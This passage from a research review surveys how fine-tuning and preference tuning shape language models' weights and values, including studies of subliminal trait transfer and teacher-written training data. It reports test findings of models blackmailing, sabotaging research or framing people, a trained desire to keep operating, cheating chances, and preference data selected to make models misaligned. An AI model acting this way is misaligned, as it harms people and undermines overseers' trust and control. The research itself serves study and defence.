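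Changes in the weights can be linked more directly to the source of the training data. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan et al., 2025) compared released models before and after tuning and counted the weights that stayed the same. DPO left 81.4% of the weights unchanged in Tülu 3 8B and 95.2% in the 70B version. Across seven preference-tuning and reinforcement learning methods, the unchanged share ranged from 68.5% to 96.0%. SFT left only about 6% to 15% unchanged.

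The changed weights were spread across nearly every weight matrix. The updates were nearly full-rank, so they could affect a matrix's output in almost every direction. Sparsity and rank are different properties. Changing only the diagonal of a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix alters 0.02% of its entries but has full rank, while adding the same number to every entry alters all of them but has a rank of one. These findings don't refute *D-STEER*, because a full-rank weight update can still shift hidden states mostly along one direction for the prompts in a particular test.

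Mukherjee and colleagues think the main cause is training on data close to the model's own distribution. They found little effect from a KL penalty, with 69.8% of weights unchanged when they included it and 68.8% when they didn't. The type of data seemed to matter much more:

| Training | Data close to the model's own distribution? | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the model's own selected answers, Qwen 2.5 Math 7B | Yes | 91.2% |
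| The same idea with repeated sampling (RAFT++) | Yes | 69.4% |
| DPO, Tülu 3 8B | Yes | 81.4% |
| SFT, Llama 3.1 8B | No | 6.8% |
| DPO, Zephyr 7B | No | 7.7% |

Both SFT and DPO appear in both groups, so the type of loss can't explain the pattern. But data can be close to the model's own distribution without being on-policy. Mukherjee and colleagues count Tülu 3's DPO data as close because the model had already been through SFT on similar data, although other models wrote many of the responses. If they are right, SFT could make off-policy pairs behave more like on-policy ones, which is what Rafailov and colleagues hoped for when they recommended fine-tuning on the chosen responses first. The comparison of Tülu with Zephyr isn't controlled, because different teams trained them with different data and settings.

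Rounding is a competing explanation. Models usually store their working weights in a format called BF16, which rounds away changes smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight's size. For a weight of 0.02, that is about 0.00008. With a learning rate of 0.000003, typical for reinforcement learning, one training step usually moves a weight by about 0.000003, so the stored number would change only after about 26 steps in the same direction.

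Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of weights received a nonzero gradient at each step, but about 99% of the stored weights did not change. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, found the same pattern in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, where about 99.4% of the BF16 weights were unchanged after each step even though over 99% of the optimizer's high-precision copies had changed. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a similar loss of small updates when DPO changes BF16 weights directly.

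Miahi and Belilovsky also tested older samples by having the model generate new responses only once every 32 steps. Over 98.5% of weights still stayed the same at each step, so sparse updates don't require strictly on-policy data, although even the oldest samples came from a recent version of the same model. They cite a finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that the sparsity disappears when training is entirely in high precision.

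Rounding explains why small changes look like no change, but it doesn't explain why SFT and reinforcement learning differ so much in the same number format. With a measure designed for BF16, *The Path Not Taken* (2025) still found that SFT typically left 0.6% to 18.8% of weights unchanged and reinforcement learning left 36% to 92%. The learning rate could account for much of this difference, because developers usually set it lower for reinforcement learning.

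The source of the data might also contribute, because another writer's style could push the same weights in the same direction at every step until the changes are large enough to survive rounding. Researchers could test this by running DPO on the same starting model twice, once with its own pairs and once with another model's, using the same learning rate and number of steps, and then comparing the weights in high precision. None of these studies did that.

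### What a small change means for robustness

Small changes can be easy to reverse for someone who has the weights. Lee and colleagues restored GPT-2's toxicity by editing seven neurons, and Raina and colleagues nearly undid DPO by subtracting one vector. But reversibility alone doesn't show that a change was shallow, because subtracting the full difference between two sets of weights restores the original model exactly, however deeply training changed it. Raina and colleagues' result is informative about depth only because a single vector contains so little information.

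A large change to the weights does not guarantee robustness either. SFT usually alters most of a model's weights, yet when Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues used it to teach models to refuse, the models mostly stopped refusing after further training on harmless instructions. The number of changed weights also predicts forgetting poorly. KL divergence predicted it better in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments.

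If an attacker can only write prompts, safety depends more on how reliably the model recognizes a harmful request and how strongly it then favors refusing. In the example with "Sorry" and "Sure", the constant shift protects against the openly harmful request but usually fails on the disguised one, because the original model hardly distinguished the disguised request from a harmless one. Increasing the shift from 5 to 8 would raise the chance of refusal from 27% to 88% for the disguised request, but also from 5% to 50% for the harmless one. To refuse the disguised request more often and the harmless one less often, training would have to change what the model recognizes, which might still take only a small change in its weights.

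## Whether values come from preference pairs, earlier fine-tuning or the model that wrote the data

Comparing weights or hidden states doesn't show which training stage gave a model its stance on immigration, or made it willing to blackmail someone in a test. In Berg and Kaiser's valence experiment, the biggest change came at the DPO stage. Studies that track what models say about contested questions mostly point to SFT instead, and some experiments from 2026 suggest much depends on which model wrote the SFT data.

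In this research, "values" are patterns in what a model writes or does, such as usually writing in favor of immigration. Researchers can measure these patterns without assuming that the model believes anything.

### Stances before and after each stage

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters through SFT and then preference tuning. They started from PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts from people in 75 countries, and selected 550 questions that call for a judgment and not just a fact, 50 on each of 11 topics. One example is "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" They measured a model's stance on a topic as follows:

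1. The model answers each question five times.
2. GPT-4o reads each answer and classifies it as supporting the topic, opposing it or neutral. The researchers record the probability GPT-4o gives to each option, not just its top choice.
3. They average these probabilities over all the answers on the topic.

Suppose a model's answers on immigration average 20% support, 70% neutral and 10% oppose before a stage of training, and 45%, 45% and 10% afterwards. Its drift is +0.25 for support and −0.25 for neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's classifications and agreed with 92% of them.

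SFT changed stances early and sometimes by a lot. Training Llama 3 3B on WildChat, a set of real conversations with a chatbot, raised its neutral share on immigration by 0.38, and the share was close to its peak after 9% of the training steps. Training the same base model on Alpaca raised the neutral share by 0.01 and support by 0.15.

These shifts match the data. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, and in a sample of those, 62% were closer to refusals than to balanced answers. Bhatia and colleagues trace this to GPT-3.5, which wrote the replies. In Alpaca, whose answers came from another OpenAI model, 67% of the relevant examples were supportive. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, so the stances were unintended. But the two datasets also have very different prompts, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of which model wrote the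 answers.

The researchers then tuned the SFT models on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF with DPO, SimPO or PPO, and concluded that this caused little or no drift. These are the changes in the support and oppose shares on three topics after training on UltraFeedback:

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 / +0.01 | +0.07 / +0.06 | +0.11 / 0.00 |
| Immigration | +0.11 / 0.00 | +0.02 / +0.10 | +0.18 / −0.01 |
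| Climate change action | +0.20 / −0.01 | +0.01 / +0.10 | +0.27 / −0.03 |

SimPO raised support for climate action by 0.27, more than Alpaca raised support for immigration during SFT, so "little or no drift" is too strong for some of these results. Still, most of the changes are well below the 0.38 that WildChat produced.

### Pairs that disagree about values

Preference tuning may have changed so little because the chosen and rejected responses in the training pairs expressed similar values. Bhatia and colleagues classified the stances of both responses in UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF pairs and found that the value gap was very small for most pairs. The responses differed mainly in length, tone and style, as other audits of preference data have found.

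Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 preference pairs about immigration. In 900 of them, both responses are neutral. In 55, the chosen response supports immigration and the rejected one opposes it, and in the other 45 the reverse is true. The 45 offset all but ten of the 55, so the model learns little about supporting immigration and much more about whatever else distinguishes the responses.

To widen the gap, the researchers had Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct write two responses to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They trained some models to prefer the supportive responses and others to prefer the opposing ones. Because Qwen wrote both responses in every pair, a model couldn't reduce its loss by learning to recognize the writer. The table shows how much the share of the favored stance rose in Llama 3 3B after SFT on WildChat. The averages are simple means of the paper's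 results for the 11 topics.

| Method | Immigration, support favored | Immigration, opposition favored | All topics, support favored | All topics, opposition favored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | +0.08 | 0.00 | +0.05 |
| DPO | +0.53 | +0.46 | +0.42 | +0.49 |
| SimPO | +0.15 | +0.02 | +0.17 | +0.01 |

Preference pairs can change a model's stances a great deal, even when another model wrote both responses. The method also seems to matter. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the differences to the three training objectives. PPO's KL penalty keeps the model close to its SFT version. DPO strengthens stances that the SFT model already favors but moves it only partway toward others. SimPO stops widening the gap between the two responses once it reaches a target size.

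The explanation for DPO doesn't fit their full results well. Pairs favoring opposition moved the model about as far as pairs favoring support, and on abortion they raised the opposing share by 0.90, almost a complete reversal. (The main text also describes the 0.46 for immigration as a rise in support, but the full results list it under opposition, which is what the training favored.)

Some of the differences may simply come from the learning rate, which was 20 times higher for DPO than for PPO and SimPO. The paper doesn't compare the methods at equal rates. PPO also didn't always preserve earlier stances. In a model that had undergone SFT on Alpaca, PPO on pairs favoring opposition raised the opposing share by an average of 0.36, compared with 0.27 for DPO. These figures are uncertain because the appendix lists identical changes for a Llama model and a Qwen model, which is almost certainly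 a copying error.

### Which way β works

*Value Drifts* also describes a smaller β in DPO as keeping the model closer to the reference model and a larger one as allowing more drift, which is the reverse of the usual reading. To bring the DPO loss for a pair down to about 0.05, the gap between the two log-ratios has to reach 30 if β is 0.1 but only 3 if β is 1, so a larger β lets the model reach the same loss with less movement. Bhatia and colleagues follow the usual reading when they discuss PPO, saying that a large β holds the model near the reference model.

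Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*. They used DPO to train models to express particular values, then prompted the models to express them. Models trained for fairness expressed it in 82% of their responses with β at 0.01 and in 39% with β at 0.9. For honesty, the rates were 59% and 16%. A few values didn't follow this pattern, including deception, which became slightly more common at higher β. Bhatia and colleagues say that their experiments confirmed their description for DPO, but that description is probably mistaken.

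### Training on one value at a time

To get a value gap without writing new pairs, Arora and colleagues searched four public datasets, including UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, for pairs in which exactly one response expressed a certain value. They labeled that response as chosen, even if the original judge had rejected it. They did this for 15 values and trained eight models separately on each value's pairs. The table shows how often three versions of Llama 3.1 8B expressed the target value when writing about political issues, averaged over the 15 values.

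| Version | No change | Prompt only | DPO only | DPO and prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.4% | 1.2% | 8.8% | 27.4% |
| After SFT | 3.0% | 33.8% | 4.1% | 38.2% |
| Instruct | 2.8% | 16.2% | 4.3% | 21.5% |

DPO clearly changed the base model but hardly changed the versions that had already been through SFT, unless a prompt also asked for the value. This fits Bhatia and colleagues' claim that SFT settles much of what later training would otherwise change. But the training was fairly light, adjusting only a small adapter, and the labels were imperfect. Human annotators found the target value in about 77% of the chosen responses overall, but in only 38% of those chosen for empathy.

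Training on one value also changed others. Models trained for justice expressed more fairness, and training for any of the values made models more inclined to validate the user's feelings. Models refused more harmful requests after training for empathy, honesty or legality, and fewer after training for creativity, which had a larger effect than training for deception or violence.

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues studied these side effects on a larger scale in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (October 2026). (This is a different team from the one behind *EOPSA*.) They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and found enough public preference pairs to train on 49 of them, with 4,000 pairs for each. They trained four Olmo 3 and Qwen3 base models on each value separately with DPO, and did the same with SFT on synthetic examples. Then they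 tested every model on all 66 values, using about 11,000 scenarios in which two values conflict.

Their score compares a with a′, the shares of scenarios in which the model acts on a value before and after training:

score = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the share rises, or (a′ − a) / a if it falls

If training for honesty raises a model's adherence to privacy from 60% to 70%, the score is 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25, because training closed a quarter of the remaining gap. A fall from 60% to 45% is divided by the starting adherence instead, which gives −0.15 / 0.60 = −0.25.

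Both methods consistently made models follow the target value. The similarity of two values' written descriptions barely predicted how training on one would affect the other (correlation 0.05). Comparing the model's activations on responses for and against each value predicted these effects much better (0.45), though a method of this kind could reach at most about 0.89. The activations grouped the values in much the same way in all eight combinations of model and training method, so the groupings may come largely from pretraining.

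These results show that 4,000 ordinary preference pairs selected for a value gap can shift a model's values. But the researchers had first removed every example related to the 66 values from their SFT data, so DPO had less earlier training on those values to override than it would have in a typical chatbot.

### Gemini with and without the later stages

Most of this evidence comes from small models. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested much larger ones in *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, an informal report from June 2026. The team applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared the results with the production models, which had also gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning.

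The two versions scored similarly on tests covering ethical dilemmas, harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, and a programming task that gave the model a chance to cheat. The researchers had not expected this result. They warn against applying it to other model families and say it may change in future versions of Gemini. They also checked for unwanted behavior on 50,000 anonymized prompts from real users, but suspect that many of the behaviors their automated graders flagged were false alarms.

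The comparison shows that Gemini's later stages changed little on these tests, but such stages might change more with different data. It also doesn't show that Gemini's values began with SFT, because they could have come from whatever produced the SFT answers. For example, if a company's previous model learned a habit through reinforcement learning and then wrote SFT answers for the next model, the next model could have the habit before its own preference tuning begins.

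### What a teacher's answers carry

Google DeepMind's team tested the role of the writer in a follow-up, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* It examined three traits of the SFT-only Gemini 3 Flash:

- **Date confusion.** The model doubts that it is really 2026 when it summarizes documents from that year.
- **Blackmail.** In a contrived scenario, the model uses compromising information to get its way.
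- **Negative emotion.** The model expresses distress when a user repeatedly says it is wrong.

The researchers took 10,000 random prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data and trained the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on them several times, changing only which model had written the answers. The trained model kept its date confusion and its tendency to blackmail when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, but not when the answers were the original ones in the Olmo data, from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, or when they came from the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. The prompts and the starting model were the same each time, so the difference must come from the answers.

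Negative emotion was an exception. It fell when the researchers switched from Gemini's usual prompts to Olmo's, and the choice of teacher made little further difference.

They then looked for the answers responsible. For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, the Gemini or Olmo answer mentioned a date. The table shows the results of treating these prompts differently from the rest.

| Answers to the date prompts | Answers to all other prompts | Date confusion after training? |
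|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Gemini's | Yes |
| Olmo data's | Olmo data's | No |
| Gemini's | Olmo data's | Yes |
| Olmo data's | Gemini's | No |
| Deleted | Gemini's | Yes |

Changing the writer for 7% of the prompts removed the trait, but deleting those prompts had almost no effect. The same was true of blackmail and the 540 prompts for which one of the answers involved role-play. The researchers think Gemini is inclined to role-play and treats the blackmail scenario as another story to act out. Using Gemini's answers for just 89 safety prompts that one of the writers had refused, under 1% of the data, was enough to raise the blackmail rate.

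Deletion may fail because it removes the clearest examples of a trait without teaching anything in their place. The remaining answers can contain milder versions that a filter misses. They may also lead the student to adopt a whole character, including how that character would react to a document from 2026. The answers in the Olmo data give the student several hundred examples of a writer without the habit, so it isn't surprising that replacement works better than deletion. Blank and colleagues' attempt to filter Olmo 3's preference pairs failed in a similar way.

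### Is this subliminal learning?

A trait can sometimes pass from one model to another through unrelated text. Cloud and colleagues named this subliminal learning in 2025. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes their basic experiment. A teacher model receives an instruction such as "You love cats" and writes sequences of numbers. The researchers filter out anything that refers to cats, then fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on the numbers. When they ask this student for its favorite animal, it says "cat" more often than it did before fine-tuning.

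The Google DeepMind team doubts that subliminal learning explains the Gemini results, because it normally requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash did not. The students also didn't simply copy their teachers' rates, since the teachers showed more date confusion than their students but were less likely to blackmail.

The argument about starting weights is weaker than it looks, because preferences can pass between different models. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, though the transfer was sometimes much stronger in one direction than the other. They also trained on artificial sequences in which each number appeared as often as in the teacher's text, but in no meaningful order. This still passed on much of the preference, so the signal can be as simple as how often the teacher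 uses certain numbers.

The date experiment is better evidence against a subliminal explanation. Replacing only the answers to date-related prompts removed the confusion, even though Gemini had written the other 93% of the data. If the trait were hidden in all of Gemini's text, the replacement should have had a much smaller effect.

### Training on reasons

A writer can also deliberately put values into the data by explaining them. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* how Anthropic reduced blackmail and similar behavior in its models. Their tests put a model in charge of a task and gave it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 took such actions after SFT on different data.

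| Training data | Harmful actions |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the model behaves well | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which it also discusses its ethical reasons | 3% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | about 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewriting step | 19% |

The first kind of training data was about 10,000 conversations that all showed the right behavior, but it helped only slightly. To get responses with better reasoning, the researchers gave the model that wrote them extra instructions about ethics, then removed those instructions before training.

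The advice data was the most efficient, using 3 million tokens compared with about 30 million for either kind of scenario. It was also the least like the tests, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. In the final rewriting step, Claude revised each response to match the relevant part of its constitution.

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the advice it learned from, so these gains didn't depend on a stronger outside teacher. They came from the content of the responses. In the Gemini experiments, by contrast, changing the model that wrote the data was enough to change the student's behavior.

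Later training also plays a larger role in Anthropic's results than in Google DeepMind's. In experiments with a smaller Claude model, the benefits of training on documents about the constitution lasted through reinforcement learning, and alignment kept improving during it. The two companies used different models, data and tests, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cover a limited range of situations and that they don't fully understand why some of the methods work.

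de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tried to isolate the effect of giving a reason. They trained Qwen3-4B on math solutions with the final answer in a box, then checked how often it boxed its answers to other kinds of questions. It did so 10.3% of the time after training on the solutions alone, and 94.5% of the time if each solution began with a sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answer. But a neutral sentence about the question being part of a larger set raised the rate to 62.5%, and de la Fuente and Conmy can't explain why. Some of the benefit of "reasons" may therefore have little to do with what they say.

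They also had GPT-4.1 write responses showing concern for animal welfare or a desire to keep operating. Then either GPT-4.1 or the student, Qwen3.5-4B, rewrote them to make the reasons more explicit. Training on GPT-4.1's versions gave the student a stronger trait than training on its own, but also lowered its score more on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Rewrites by a larger Qwen model preserved the score about as well as the student's own, while rewrites by Claude Sonnet 5 lowered it. Familiar text seems to protect the student's existing abilities whether or not the student wrote it, much as in the research on forgetting.

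Values from SFT can also weaken with further training. When de la Fuente and Conmy continued training a Qwen3-32B model on its own answers to ordinary prompts, it lost up to 88% of the improvement that earlier alignment training had made on tests of harmful behavior. A version first trained on documents about the intended values lost at most 39%. They ran this test only once for each model. In another experiment, mixing the model's own ordinary answers into the alignment data from the start preserved both its GPQA score and the new behavior.

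### Have researchers tested preference pairs?

The teacher experiments and most of the work on reasons used SFT, and preference pairs could work differently. If one model writes both responses, its habits should appear about equally often among the chosen and rejected responses and mostly cancel out, which doesn't happen in mixed-source pairs. Blank and colleagues found results that fit this prediction for one trait, giving in to a user who objects, but they didn't measure broader values.

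The judge can pass on a preference too, even when the student writes every response. In Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, the student wrote five number sequences for each prompt. The judge was a copy of the same model with an instruction to love a certain animal, and it scored each sequence y by how much the instruction changed its probability:

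score(y) = log p(y | loves cats) − log p(y | neutral instruction)

Suppose one sequence has log-probabilities of −40 with the cat instruction and −41 without it, so its score is 1. Another has log-probabilities of −39 and −38.5, so its score is −0.5. The first scores higher, although the second is more probable in both cases. The highest-scoring sequence became the chosen response, and the lowest-scoring one became the rejected response.

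DPO on these pairs passed the judge's preference on to the student for two of the three animals tested, and reversing the labels pushed the student away from those animals. The effect was weaker and less consistent when the judge stated its choice in text, as AI judges normally do. A preference for cats is also very different from a moral value. But the experiment shows that on-policy pairs can still transmit unwanted influence, because each label carries information from the judge.

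Selecting pairs can have a similar effect. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) uses a method by Aden-Ali and colleagues. A model with a hidden instruction scores the pairs in an existing dataset, and the researchers keep the highest-scoring ones. The selected pairs look unrelated to the instruction, but DPO on them made several models more sycophantic or more misaligned, depending on the instruction. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) applies the same method to HH-RLHF and other public datasets, with an instruction to love owls.

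None of these experiments measures how the effect on values differs between training a model on its own pairs and training it on another model's, with the same prompts and judge. Bhatia and colleagues' 550 questions would suit such a test. The test would also need a version in which one outside model writes both responses, to separate the effect of unfamiliar text from the effect of a difference between two writers.
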